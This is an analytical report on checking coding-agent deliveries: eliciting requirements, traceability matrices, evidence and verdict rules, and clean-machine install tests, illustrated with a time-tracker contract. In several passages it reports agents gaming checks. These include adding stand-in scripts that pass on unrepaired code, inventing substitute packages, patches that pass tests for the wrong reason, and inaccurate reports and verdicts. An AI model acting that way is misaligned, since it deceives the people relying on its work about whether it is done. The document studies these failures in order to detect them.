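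HireNimbus wrote a detailed contract for taking payments in a mobile app. One term required the software to take the amount payable from the total on the customer's quote and never recalculate it. The agent's code passed the tests after two rounds, but two faults surfaced later. Final invoices ignored deposits customers had paid outside Stripe, the payment service, and discounts didn't carry through correctly to the amount charged. Sengupta and colleagues traced both faults to the contract, which didn't cover those cases. The tests couldn't catch the faults because another agent had written the tests from the same contract.

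In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing requirements matter. They built 100 tasks from real freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. A second model, playing the client, has the complete requirements but reveals only what the agent asks about. A third model checks the client's answers before the agent sees them. When the agent has no more questions, it builds the software without further help. It passes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test.

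GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% of the tasks. It met 88.5% of the individual requirements, so its failed deliveries still met about two-thirds of theirs on average. One advantage of judging each requirement separately is that the results show how much is left to do when a delivery fails.

Li and colleagues then varied the information available to two of the cheapest models. The table gives the share of tasks each one passed.

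| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request and files | 6% | 5% |
| The same, plus questions during coding | 26% | 13% |
| The same, plus questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

The first row probably exaggerates how badly the agents did, so it supports the objection less strongly than it seems to. The incomplete request can leave out how to start the software and what form its output should take, so a sensible program could fail only because the tests couldn't operate it. Even without asking any questions, GPT-5.6 Luna met 37.5% of the individual requirements.

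Lu and colleagues found a similar gap in real conversations. For work that ran over several sessions, a list written from the developer's first message fully covered only 26% of the requirements still in force at the end, compared with 75% for a list written from the whole record. They attribute part of the remaining gap to strict grading, but the first message is clearly a poor basis for a contract.

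### Asking before building

Defenders of contracts reply that someone should ask the client questions before the work starts. The SWE-Clar results support this. Asking first closed 62% of the gap between the incomplete request and the complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

Asking during coding helped much less. Li and colleagues suggest that agents may confuse assumptions they have already dropped with the current requirements. Both models scored lower on questions testing their understanding of the requirements when they had asked during coding, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

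Clients can also answer many of these questions early. Li and colleagues checked when each requirement missing from the first request came up in the original Upwork conversations. On average, 69.2% came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Nearly a third came up later, and the timestamps don't show when the freelancer began building.

The agents stopped asking questions too soon. When they were ready to build, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. A contract's structure could help, because every empty field suggests a question. HireNimbus also keeps records of what particular kinds of software usually need and uses them to write new contracts. A record for payments could now include deposits and discounts, but these records only help with omissions that somebody has already run into.

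An agent can misunderstand the answer it gets. Of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, agents got about 3% to 6% wrong, depending on the model, and others only partly right. The simulated client made mistakes too. The checking model sent back draft answers to 561 of 4,418 questions, and slightly more than half of those first drafts were wrong. If Ines reads the finished contract before the agent starts, she has a chance to catch both kinds of mistake.

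Real clients will probably be harder to question than the one in SWE-Clar, which had complete and consistent requirements from the start. Li and colleagues also left out jobs, such as design work, whose results are hard to test objectively. Clients may find it hardest to say what they want in those jobs.

### When the requirements change

Questions can't reveal a requirement the client hasn't thought of yet. In Lu and colleagues' logs, 34 tasks ran over more than one session, with 40 later sessions in total. In 33 of those 40 sessions, the developer added, changed or clarified requirements. Lu and colleagues labelled what each later session contributed, and 27.6% of the labels were for modifying or replacing an earlier requirement.

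*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents perform when requirements arrive in stages. Each of its 61 tasks extends an existing program in two to eight stages. In a drawing program, for example, the user first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape. A task succeeds only if the final program meets every requirement from every stage and its original features still work.

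Twelve models attempted every task under three conditions:

- With the complete specification at the start and one session to implement it, they succeeded in 40.3% of runs.
- With requirements in stages, they succeeded in 51.6%.
- With requirements in stages and reports of what had failed, they succeeded in 64.1%.

All twelve models did worse with the complete specification than with staged requests. This seems to count against writing everything down first and to conflict with SWE-Clar, where agents did best with the complete requirements.

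The two results are compatible, though. In SWE-Clar, agents without the complete requirements might never learn some of them. In Feng and colleagues' study, all the requirements existed before any agent started, and the conditions differed in when the agent saw them. So their result is evidence about how to hand over a contract. It doesn't show that working without one is better. Ines could write all ten items in advance and still give the agent R1 and R2 first.

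Even the advice to work in stages is uncertain. Agents with staged requirements got several turns, while those with the complete specification got one session. The evaluator also left anything that already worked out of each new request, which directed the agent to what was missing. Separating these effects would require giving an agent the complete specification and the same number of turns, and the study has no such condition.

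Feng and colleagues' other results show why a client still needs the whole list when requirements arrive gradually. Of the requirements that had passed and were checked again later, 11.4% failed. In 20.9% of cases where an agent repaired one requirement, another stated requirement was still unmet. A client who checked only the latest request would have missed these failures.

So the contract has to be able to change without anyone losing track of it. People usually number its versions and mark replaced items as superseded instead of deleting them. Suppose Ines learns in the second week that her accountant wants one row per client in the export instead of one per entry. Version 2 would mark R4 as superseded by a new item, R8, and cite the accountant's message. It would keep R4's old wording so that nobody later mistakes it for a requirement the agent forgot. Evidence for R4 would not count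 towards R8. Somebody would also have to update the interface, which lists the old columns, and C1, which refers to R4 by number.

Versions also help to determine why a check failed. HireNimbus distinguishes a bug, where the software violates a clear contract, from a gap or an ambiguity in the contract. The agent should fix a bug, but someone has to fix a gap or an ambiguity in the contract before the agent tries again. In Ines's case, an export with one row per entry meets version 1 of the contract but not version 2, so the agent has more work to do but didn't make a mistake.

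There is less evidence for this part of the reply than for asking questions early. The client in SWE-Clar never changes its requirements, and Feng and colleagues only add them. Replacing a requirement may well be harder than adding one, because the agent has to remove behaviour that the earlier tests required, and somebody has to notice that those tests are now wrong.

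## Every requirement needs its own evidence: linking items to evidence

Ines's contract lists ten items and the evidence she expects for each. When the agent delivers the tracker, someone has to work out which items each test result, file and screenshot relates to. The usual tool for this is a traceability matrix, a table that links each contract item to its evidence.

### An old practice and its weakness

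In 1994, Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein defined requirements traceability as the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement" both forwards and backwards, according to Panda's *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026). This means tracing a requirement forward to the code and tests that deal with it, and tracing a piece of code back to the requirement that called for it.

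Some industries require developers to trace every requirement to its implementation and to the check that verified it, and to be able to show an auditor the links. *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) names standards that require this for cars (ISO 26262), medical devices (IEC 62304) and aircraft (DO-178C).

Companies usually keep these links in a spreadsheet or a separate requirements tool, so the links go out of date as the code changes. If a programmer deletes the function that implements a requirement, the link to it remains. The outdated link causes no error, so it can go unnoticed until the next audit. Updating the links by hand is also expensive. In a survey of 55 practitioners that Schlathölter cites, 80% named cost as the main barrier to traceability. Coding agents probably add to this cost because they produce more changes for someone to record.

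ReqToCode puts the links in the code. For each requirement, a generator creates a small named element that Schlathölter calls a Traceable. Programmers refer to the Traceable in the code that implements the requirement and in the tests that check it. If someone withdraws the requirement, the generator marks the Traceable as deprecated, and the build gives a warning wherever the code refers to it. After a grace period the generator deletes the Traceable, and any code that still refers to it no longer compiles. If Ines replaced R4 with a new export requirement, every test still linked to R4 would produce a warning.

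A requirement's wording can also change while its name stays the same, which wouldn't break the build. For this case, ReqToCode compares the dates on which the requirement and its code last changed. In Schlathölter's example, a requirement to validate a sensor's range gains the words "and unit" on 18 February, but the code last changed on 29 January, so the system flags the pair for review. It also flags code that changed when its requirement didn't, which will probably produce many false alarms because most bug fixes change the code but not the requirement.

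The build can only confirm that a link exists. A programmer could refer to the sensor requirement in code that validates nothing, and the code would still compile. Schlathölter acknowledges that the method guarantees "structural presence, not semantic correctness".

### What a piece of evidence has to record

To judge whether the evidence at the end of a link is any good, someone needs to know more than that a test passed. Gao describes an evidence item by five fields, written (h, c, p, o, w). For R1, which requires the tracker to record an entry, they would be:

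- *Source digest (h):* a fingerprint computed from the exact source code that ran. If anyone changes the code, the digest changes too.
- *Check (c):* the test or procedure, here the end-to-end test that saves an entry and reads it back.
- *Phase (p):* the part of the run that the observation comes from, such as startup, the body of the test or cleanup.
- *Operation (o):* the action the item is about, here saving the entry.
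- *Witness (w):* the recorded sign that the operation worked, here the list showing the same values after saving.

The digest prevents people from mixing evidence from different versions. *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) enforces this by freezing the software before a separate testing agent examines it. The tester can run the frozen version but can't edit it, so every observation belongs to one version and the tester can't repair the software it is judging.

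The phase matters because software can behave differently the first time it does something. Gao gives an example from zstd, a compression library, in which a check required zstd to decode data without requesting any memory. The unrepaired version requested four bytes the first time it decoded an empty block of data, and none after it had warmed up. Someone who ran the check only after a warm-up would have recorded a pass and missed the request on first use.

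### A witness from the wrong operation

A missing link between the operation and the witness explains how Qwen3-Coder's Django patch, which flushed on every write but left explicit flushes without effect, passed its official test. The test has four steps:

1. It writes "Working...".
2. It flushes explicitly.
3. It writes "OK".
4. It checks that the underlying stream has received a flush.

Most of the fields look fine. The digest belongs to the patched code, the check is the official one and the observation comes from the body of the test. The operation is the explicit flush in step 2. But the witness is a flag that any flush sets, and it doesn't record which step set it.

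Gao reran the unchanged test and traced where each flush came from. With Qwen3-Coder's patch, there were two flushes, both from the writes in steps 1 and 3. The table compares that patch with the original code, the human repair and the patches from another model, Devstral.

| Code | Official test | Flushes from step 2 | Explicit flush works | Output object that can't flush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
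| Original | Fails | 0 | No | Works |
| Human repair | Passes | 1 | Yes | Works |
| Qwen3-Coder's patch | Passes | 0 | No | Crashes |
| Devstral's patches | Passes | 1 | Yes | Works |

The usual check on a test, that it fails on the old code and passes on the human repair, doesn't help here. Let T be the official test's results on the original code, the patch and the human repair, in that order, and let O be 1 if an explicit flush works and 0 if it doesn't. Then

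T(Qwen3-Coder) = T(Devstral) = (fail, pass, pass), but O(Qwen3-Coder) = 0 and O(Devstral) = 1.

Any rule based only on T gives both patches the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Telling the patches apart requires another observation, which Gao got by clearing the record of flushes just before step 2.

The trace also showed that the human repair produced two flushes, which Gao hadn't predicted. Only one came from step 2. The other seems to happen during cleanup, because Python flushes an output object when it disposes of it. Gao then deleted step 2 from the test, and the human repair still passed. It failed, as it should, only in a version of the test that also bypassed the object's own writes and kept the object in memory until after the check. So even for a correct repair, the official test's result didn't depend on the operation it was meant to check.

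This example involves one bug and one faulty patch, which Qwen3-Coder produced in two separate runs. It shows that an official test can pass for the wrong reason, but not how often that happens.

### Rules for the verdict

After linking evidence to an item, a reviewer needs a rule for deciding whether the item is met, unmet or unknown. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives clear rules for this, used in a system that checks agents operating phones and computers through the screen. These agents don't deliver code, but the problem is similar, because an agent may report that it saved a note when it didn't.

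VeriCUA separates *attested* evidence from *asserted* evidence. Attested evidence is an observation of the result, such as the contents of the saved file. Asserted evidence records what the agent intended or claimed, such as its closing message or a screenshot taken before it pressed "save". Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it can never make an item met. When the verifier has access to the machine afterwards, the rules are:

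- *Met:* at least one attested observation of something that lasts, such as a stored file, confirms the requirement.
- *Unmet:* two separate checks contradict the requirement.
- *Unknown:* the evidence does neither.

A failed search for a file counts only as weak evidence, presumably because the verifier may have looked in the wrong folder. The system also rejects any finding that cites a check that never ran.

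On Android app tasks, VeriCUA accepted 7.7% of failed attempts, while a judge model that assessed each attempt in a single pass accepted 15.4%. On scientific desktop software, VeriCUA accepted 5.4% and the judge model 24.8%. Some of this improvement comes from the attempts VeriCUA left undecided, 18% of the Android ones and 30% of the scientific ones, which Sun and colleagues count as rejections. On general desktop tasks, VeriCUA recognised 71.3% of successful attempts, slightly fewer than the judge model's 75.0%. So a strict rule for counting a requirement as met reduces false acceptance but can increase false rejection.

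An item may also have several pieces of evidence that disagree. Arief, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, built a tool called VNVSPEC that collects test results under each requirement. ("V&V" stands for verification and validation.) Its default policy is strict:

- If any result is a failure, the requirement fails.
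- If nothing fails but any result is inconclusive, the requirement is inconclusive.
- The requirement passes only if every result is a pass.

A skipped test counts as inconclusive, and so does a requirement that should have a test but has none. A requirement with nine passing tests and one skipped test is therefore inconclusive. The rule is this strict because the skipped test is often the one that matters. For example, if R3 had one test for ordinary totals and another for entries that run past midnight, and the second crashed, there would be no evidence for the point Ines had to clarify.

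Arief and colleagues also explain why failing to prove that a requirement holds doesn't mean the software violates it. In their example, an image filter's blur score has to stay above a threshold however someone slightly alters the image. A mathematical method can sometimes prove this for a given image, but its estimates are cautious, so it can fail to prove something true. They record a failed proof as inconclusive, and record a failure only when someone finds an altered image that breaks the rule.

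VNVSPEC also compares each report with the previous one, so if someone deletes a test, the lost evidence shows up as a regression. It validates its own specification of 36 requirements in about half a second, but only its makers have evaluated it, and only on itself.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called Sauron that marks a criterion as unmet, rather than unknown, if it runs out of budget before deciding. Ines would send the delivery back either way, since her contract treats unmet and unknown items alike. But the verdict affects whether the next step is to change the software or check it again. An agent told that R6 is unmet when the evidence is only missing might rewrite an installer that already works.

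### Reading the matrix in both directions

To check the links forwards, a reviewer starts from each item and looks for its evidence. An item with none is a gap. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a "Compliance Matrix" that Salesforce engineers use to map each success criterion to the code and tests that support it. One feature had more than 4,500 passing tests, but no one could tell from that count alone whether any of them covered a particular criterion. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't compare results with and without the matrix.

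Reading backwards means starting from each change in the delivered code and asking which item called for it. Panda tested an automatic version of this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5-turbo wrote Python programs for 20 and 50 tasks, and had to put a requirement number beside every non-trivial line. Panda then planted unrequested code, such as extra functions and imports, all of which passed the functional tests. A search for requirement numbers that don't appear in the specification caught 86.4% of the planted code in Claude's programs and 88.0% in GLM's, with no false alarms on the untouched programs.

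These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the planted code was supposed to cite invented numbers such as REQ-099, which the search looks for. The search missed lines that cited no requirement, and it would also miss an unrequested feature that cited a real one. A person who compares what the code does with what the item requires is more likely to notice unrequested code.

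A change without an item isn't always a mistake, since it may be supporting code that several items need, or it may reveal a requirement missing from the contract. But extra features are unwelcome under Ines's contract, so if the agent added a reminder that pops up every evening, she could ask for its removal. The scope item wouldn't catch the reminder if all its code were inside the folder the agent is allowed to change.

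### Checking a constraint and a scope limit

A test can trigger a feature like the export and check the result. A constraint such as C1 is harder to test because it has to hold while the user does everything else. The evidence for C1 is therefore a repeat of the checks for R1 to R6 with the network off.

The evidence also has to show that the network was off, for example by recording that a web page failed to load both before and after the run. Without that record, the tracker might have passed while the laptop was still connected. Results from the ordinary run don't count towards C1 because, as Gao puts it, a changed setting makes "a different experiment".

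C2 requires the tracker to open Ines's three old data files. A test compares every entry with a printout from the old program. Someone also needs to confirm that the files haven't changed, because the agent could have converted them to a format the tracker reads more easily. The scope item, S1, covers this check.

For S1, the simplest method is to compare digests. VeriCUA similarly takes a digest of the stored data before and after its own inspection to make sure the inspection changes nothing. In Ines's case, someone computes a digest for every file outside `tracker/` in the starting revision and again in the delivered revision. The two lists have to be identical, with no files added or missing.

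The digests would still match if the agent edited a file and then restored it, or ran a forbidden command that didn't change the files. A contract that limits the agent's actions therefore also needs a log of those actions.

Sanayei and colleagues tested verifiers on 2,586 criteria for personal-assistant tasks, 411 of which concerned what the agent did along the way. They used a score that reaches 1 when a verifier finds every unmet criterion and raises no false alarms. On those 411 criteria, a verifier called Sauron, which reads both the log and the final state, scored 0.97, while Gandalf, which reads only the final state, scored 0.90. Access to the log isn't enough by itself, since another verifier with access scored only 0.82.

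### The time tracker's matrix

Suppose the agent has finished the tracker and run its tests on the development machine. The digest of the delivered revision begins with `b71e`, and the digest of a revision from the previous day begins with `9c04`.

| Item | Evidence | Revision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: record an entry | The test saved an entry, and the list showed the same values | `b71e` | Met |
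| R2: edit an entry | The test changed every field. The list and total updated, with no duplicate | `b71e` | Met |
| R3: monthly total per client | The totals matched those worked out by hand, including an entry from 23:00 on 31 March to 01:00 | `b71e` | Met |
| R4: export to CSV | The exported file, and a screenshot of it open in Ines's spreadsheet program | `b71e` | Met |
| R5: entries survive a restart | The restart test passed | `9c04` | Unknown |
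| R6: installs on a clean machine | None | None | Unknown |
| R7: a new user succeeds unaided | None | None | Unknown |
| C1: works without a network | None | None | Unknown |
| C2: existing data files stay readable | Every entry in the three files matched the printout | `b71e` | Met |
| S1: only the tracker's folder changes | Every file outside `tracker/` has the same digest as at the start | `b71e` | Met |

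Every test has passed, yet four of the ten items are open.

R5 is open because its evidence is out of date. The restart test runs separately from the others because it has to close the program. After the test last ran, the agent changed how the tracker saves accented letters, so the old result still holds for `9c04` but isn't evidence about `b71e`. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) calls this a break in evidence continuity, which happens when someone reuses an evaluation "across a change it did not observe".

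The other three have no evidence. R6 is unknown because the agent started the tracker from its development folder and never used the installer. R7 is unknown because nobody new to the tracker has tried it, and C1 is unknown because the network was on throughout. Resolving these items will require a clean machine and a person who hasn't seen the tracker before.

Under Ines's acceptance rule, this delivery goes back, although no item is unmet. For now, only checking remains, and the agent has no reason to change the code.

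### A full matrix of weak evidence

People can fill every row of a matrix and still accept incomplete software. The browser piano test, whose "plays the sound" step did nothing, would appear in a matrix as a pass, and so would the official test for the Django flush. Links also take little effort to create. VNVSPEC makes them automatically wherever a requirement's number appears in a test's name or even in a comment. A full matrix may even be riskier than a list of passing tests, because it looks more thorough.

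Agents sometimes produce evidence like this themselves. Gao searched 2,283 submitted patches and confirmed five cases in which the agent had added a script that replaced part of the program with a stand-in. All five scripts passed on the unrepaired code, so a pass was no evidence of a repair. In one case, the script loaded the real Django but supplied the database results itself, so the code that sorts them never ran. Two of the agents submitted their work after such a script had passed.

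Azarang's paper, from August 2026, offers a useful way to state the objection. It separates three questions:

- *Provenance* asks where something came from.
- *Traceability* asks how things relate to each other.
- *Justifiability* asks whether the evidence available at the time was good enough to permit the decision.

Only the question of justifiability can lead to a refusal. Azarang writes about releasing AI systems and doesn't discuss requirement matrices, but the same problem arises there. In one case, an automated release process approved an AI system based on 14 evidence records, and in every one the field that should have identified the tested system was empty. The process had all its records, but none of its checks detected that they couldn't be tied to the system being released.

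A matrix that lists only items and evidence provides traceability. Its defenders can argue that each link should also state why the evidence is enough. Safety engineers already do something similar with Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, which includes a "justification" box to support a step in the argument.

For R3, a better reason than "the totals test passes" is that the test compares the tracker's totals with totals worked out by hand and includes an entry that crosses midnight at the end of a month, the one case with a special rule in the contract. Someone can check each part of that reason against the test and the contract.

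For the Django flush, the reason would have to be that the stream received a flush and that only an explicit flush could have caused it. The second claim is false for Qwen3-Coder's patch, which adds a flush to every write, and a reader could see this from the patch. This seems to me the best argument for stating reasons, because it puts into words an assumption that is otherwise hidden in the test.

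Sauron automates part of this. Each claim must cite the exact place that supports it, and one component checks the claim against that place. Another component then decides whether the verified claims are enough to support the verdict. In one example, an assistant's saved report gave a user's Amazon spending as $1,147, while the account data the assistant had retrieved came to $1,832.48. Both figures matched their sources, and comparing them showed that the report was wrong.

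Sanayei and colleagues also tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, where one run in each pair had a planted fault. It detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. These figures cover the whole system on assistant tasks, so they only indirectly support adding reasons to a software matrix.

A correct verdict can also come with wrong reasons. In one of Gao's experiments, models judged checks from the records of their runs. All 122 verdicts they delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported the facts and another 11 claimed more than the evidence allowed. Someone who read only the verdicts would have missed all 27 flawed responses, so stated reasons help only if somebody takes the time to read them critically.

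They can also become an excuse for skipping a check. The agent could argue that R5's old result still holds because the later change affected only accented letters. That may be true, but rerunning the restart test is quicker than working out whether it is.

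## The product must work when delivered: building and installing it

R6 is still open because nobody has used the installer. The agent ran its tests in its development folder, on a computer where it had installed software throughout the project.

People who hold the product view think judging should start with the installer. They define the delivery as what the user receives, so they don't count a test in the agent's own folder as evidence about it. They begin by taking the package to a clean machine, which can be a computer or a container.

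A contract can include such checks, as Ines's does, but under the product view no other item counts unless these checks pass. If the tracker won't install, Ines can't record any hours with it, no matter how many other items have passing tests.

### From source code to a running program

Four steps lie between the source code and a program on the user's screen. The user journey comes after them.

| Step | What someone runs | What counts as a pass | What they keep |
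|---|---|---|---|
| Build: turn the source code into a form the computer can run | The build command, on a fresh copy of the delivered revision | The command ends without an error and produces the expected files | The full output and the digest of the source |
| Package: collect the program and what it needs into one file | The packaging command | The package exists, contains every expected file and comes from this build | The package's own digest and a list of its contents |
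| Install: put the program on a clean machine | The package, following only the delivered instructions | Installation finishes without anyone adding or changing anything | The installer's log and a list of what was on the machine beforehand |
| Launch: start the program as the user would | The installed program, from its icon or start command | The first window opens, or the service answers a request, and the program keeps running | A screen recording or saved response, with any error messages |

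Building from a fresh copy often reveals an undeclared dependency, which is other software that the program needs but that isn't listed in the file installation tools read. *HerAgent* (2026), which describes a system for setting up coding environments, gives the example of pandas, a Python library for data analysis, whose build stopped because it couldn't import a tool called mesonpy.

Files may be missing from the package, and sometimes the package itself is missing. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where models build AI agents, 28 builds by three of the seven models ended without a submission. A package can also be out of date. If the agent fixes the code but doesn't repackage it, the user still receives the old fault. Recording the package's digest together with the source digest makes an outdated package easy to notice.

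Installing the software on a clean machine exposes dependencies that happened to be on the agent's computer. But an installation can finish with a dependency still missing. In another case from *HerAgent*, the Python package sounddevice was installed but failed to load because the machine didn't have PortAudio, the audio library it relies on.

Launching the program reveals faults such as wrong paths and missing configuration. For example, a program that looks for its settings in the developer's home folder may start only for the developer. In *RepoGenesis*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents write complete web services from requirements documents. Some services couldn't start because the start script was missing or malformed. Others used syntax that the installed version of their framework no longer accepted.

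Simpler checks miss many problems. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reports a comparison of two ways to check whether a project's dependencies are in place. When a tool only read the code and looked for missing imports, 90% of the projects passed, but only 38% passed when the container had to load the dependencies. Agents also rely on inadequate checks. *DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can set up research software well enough to run an experiment from the original paper. According to Matter, 102 of the 181 failures recorded in DeployBench happened because the agent stopped too early, after checks that didn't fully cover the task.

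### When a step fails

If installation fails, nobody can try to launch the program, so the launch result is unknown rather than failed, because the startup code may be fine. Similarly, the pytest crash that Gao studied kept four checks from running, so their results were also unknown.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Take it from Here*, use this rule in a study of agents that take over a project partway through. Each agent gets the earlier conversation with the client, a new request and the existing files. Three checks then decide whether the delivery is complete:

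- The *build check* confirms that the project builds or, for documents and circuit-board designs, that the files are valid.
- The *target test* confirms that the agent made the requested change.
- The *regression check* confirms that specified earlier requirements still hold.

A delivery counts as complete only if all three checks pass. If the build fails, the checking program marks the other two as skipped, not failed. If the checking program itself breaks, the result stays pending until someone fixes the program and checks the same submission again. The result should also stay pending if a clean machine's disk fills up during installation, since that isn't a failure of the software.

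Six combinations of model and harness each attempted 37 requests, and 51.35% of the 222 attempts passed the regression check, which tests whether earlier behaviour still works. Attempts that failed the build check skipped the regression check and were counted as not passing it. Of the 130 attempts that passed the build check, 114 (88%) also passed the regression check, so most of the shortfall came from failed builds rather than broken earlier behaviour.

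### Why these checks belong early

The agent can run all four steps on the first day, using a version of the tracker with one empty window and no features, and repeat them after each change. If installation later fails, the cause is probably something that changed since the last success. Had nobody tried the installer until the end, the cause could be anywhere in the project.

Late checks are also risky because one fault blocks every step after it. Suppose that 90% of deliveries build. Of those, 80% package correctly, then 90% of the packages install, and 70% of the installed programs launch. The share that gets through is

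0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.4536,

or about 45%. No single step looks disastrous, yet more than half of the deliveries never start. The multiplication works only because each rate covers just the deliveries that passed the step before.

Out of 1,000 deliveries, 100 would stop at the build, 180 at packaging, 72 at installation and 194 at launch. If every packaging fault were repaired and those 180 deliveries then did as well as the others, only 113 of them would launch, raising the total to 57%. The other 67 would fail at installation or launch because of a second fault. A team that starts checking on the last day can therefore repair one fault and then find another.

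*Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation in End-to-End CLI Tool Scenarios* (2026) examines command-line tools that agents wrote from scratch. In 23.3% of runs, the agent produced no installable package. In one of these runs, the agent typed a Go program's list of dependencies by hand instead of running the command that generates it. Another 13.2% crashed when run. The paper describes the 13.2% both as a share of all runs and as a share of those that installed, so between 63% and 67% of runs produced a tool that installed and ran without crashing.

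### How often generated projects run

*AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether projects written by coding agents run with only the dependencies the agents declare. The researchers gave 100 prompts to each of three agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, producing 300 projects in Python, JavaScript and Java. Every prompt asked for everything needed to run the project in a clean environment. The researchers installed only what the agent had listed and tried each project on an Ubuntu machine that they reset between attempts.

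Of the 300 projects, 205 ran without any help, or 68.3%. The researchers sorted the other 95 by cause:

| Cause | Projects |
|---|---|
| Faults in the code, such as wrong file locations or malformed build files | 50 |
| Output too malformed to process | 16 |
| Other faults, such as conflicting package versions | 15 |
| Undeclared dependency | 10 |
| Conflict with the system | 4 |

Undeclared dependencies caused only about one failure in ten. The clean machine was still useful for the rest, because a wrong file location can also go unnoticed on the computer where the agent wrote the code. The count is strict, because 14 of the 95 projects ran but needed an outside service, such as a database, to work fully.

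The paper gives two different figures for the share of projects with incomplete dependency lists, 13% in one place and 4.3% in another. Its breakdown by agent and language adds up to 13 projects, which supports the lower figure. An incomplete list doesn't always stop a program from running. One agent declared three packages for a machine-learning project and left out numpy, which the code also imports. The project ran anyway, presumably because installing scikit-learn, one of the three, also installs numpy.

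In a larger follow-up, *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) also measured how well agents repair these faults. Three agents attempted 50 tasks in each of four languages, in containers that held little more than that language's tools. When a project failed, the researchers copied the error message into the conversation and let the agent try again, up to ten times.

First-attempt success ranged from 18% for Claude in Java to 96% for Claude in JavaScript. After repairs, every combination of agent and language reached at least 94%, and most repairs took no more than three rounds. In C++, 32 of Claude's 50 projects failed at first, 28 of them because they relied on a system library, such as OpenSSL, already being installed. Claude repaired all 28 after being given the errors.

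I think this is the best evidence for running the checks early. The agent can easily repair most of these faults once it sees the error, but a user who runs into one may not know what to do.

The follow-up also compares the dependencies an agent declares, those the installation tool installs and those the program loads when it runs. In JavaScript, the tool installed an average of 11.4 times as many packages as the agent had declared. The agent hadn't declared about 62% of the packages that the programs loaded, mostly because declared packages bring in others. About 49% of the declared packages never loaded.

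The libraries a program loads depend on how someone uses it. Vangala and Malik give the example of a program that uses one library for matrices and another for reading JSON data. A run that only handles matrices doesn't test the second library. Similarly, the tracker could open its first window even if a library needed only for the export were missing. Launching the tracker is therefore a minimum check, and the feature tests have to run on the installed program too.

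These rates can't predict whether a particular delivery will install. In the 2025 study, 80% of Claude's Java projects and all of Gemini's Python projects ran. In the follow-up, the first-attempt rates for the same model and language pairs were 18% and 32%. The two studies used different tasks, prompts and model versions, and the follow-up's prompts also asked for the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency.

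Vangala and Malik had Claude do every task three times, and it never declared the same set of dependencies in all three runs of a task. So if an agent generates a project again, someone has to repeat the installation check.

Peng and colleagues tested larger products, web services with up to 45 operations that other programs can call. Overall, 115 of 360 attempts (31.9%) deployed successfully. Java services deployed more often than Python ones (41.67% against 28.41%), the reverse of the order in the 2025 study.

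The amount of code an agent had written was a poor guide to whether the service would start. The MetaGPT harness, running Claude, covered 73% of the required operations in Python, but only 13% of its Python services deployed. A reviewer reading the code might reasonably have thought it was nearly finished.

### The time tracker on a clean machine

Ines borrows a newly set-up Windows 11 laptop, copies the installer for revision `b71e` onto it and starts a screen recording. The installer copies its files and then starts the tracker once to create an empty data file. It stops there with an error message about a missing library.

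The agent added this library when it changed how the tracker saves accented letters. It installed the library on its own computer but never added it to the list that the packaging tool reads. Every test passed there because the library was present. The result on the laptop is evidence against R6, which changes from unknown to unmet. C1 stays unknown because nobody has tried the tracker with the network off.

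The agent reads C1, which requires that Ines be able to install the tracker without a network, and puts the library inside the installer. This produces a new revision, `e3d8`. Making the installer download the library might have been the quickest repair, but it would have met R6 on a connected laptop without meeting C1.

Ines resets the laptop before trying again, since the failed installation may have left files behind. She installs the new version with the network on and opens it. Then she resets the laptop once more, switches the network off and confirms that a web page won't load. She installs the tracker again, runs the checks for R1 to R5 on the installed program, and confirms at the end that the page still won't load.

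| Step | `b71e`, network on | `e3d8`, network on | `e3d8`, network off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Pass | Pass | Same build |
| Package | Library missing | Pass | Same package |
| Install | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Launch | Unknown | Pass | Pass |
| Checks for R1 to R5 | Unknown | Not yet run | Pass |

`e3d8` now meets R6 and C1. The packaging entry for `b71e` is a later correction. The packaging command had finished without an error, and only the failed installation showed that the package was incomplete.

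The repair also made the earlier results out of date. The evidence for C2 and S1 came from `b71e`, so someone has to repeat those checks. The ordinary checks for R1 to R5 also need another run, because a program can behave differently when it finds a network. Someone should also confirm that the installer contains the published library, since Matter found that agents often invented a stand-in for a package they couldn't obtain, and the tests still passed.

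### Software that runs but does the wrong thing

Software can install and start without doing its job. *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation in End-to-End CLI Tool Scenarios* describes a file-deletion tool that ran without error but deleted nothing. In 6.7% of runs, the tool finished normally but had no effect on the system.

The gap can be much wider. In *RepoGenesis*, Copilot running Claude deployed 95.45% of its Python services but scored only 23.67% on the functional tests. Deployment can't have been a prerequisite for passing those tests, though, because another tool, Antigravity, scored higher on them (19.17%) than on deployment (13.64%).

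*Take it from Here* provides stronger evidence for the objection. On average, only 4.95% of attempts passed all three checks. The researchers then gave the agents the correct requirements, so the agents no longer had to work them out from the conversation.

| Share of attempts that passed | Conversation and request | Correct requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Build check | 58.56% | 96.40% |
| Regression check | 51.35% | 90.99% |
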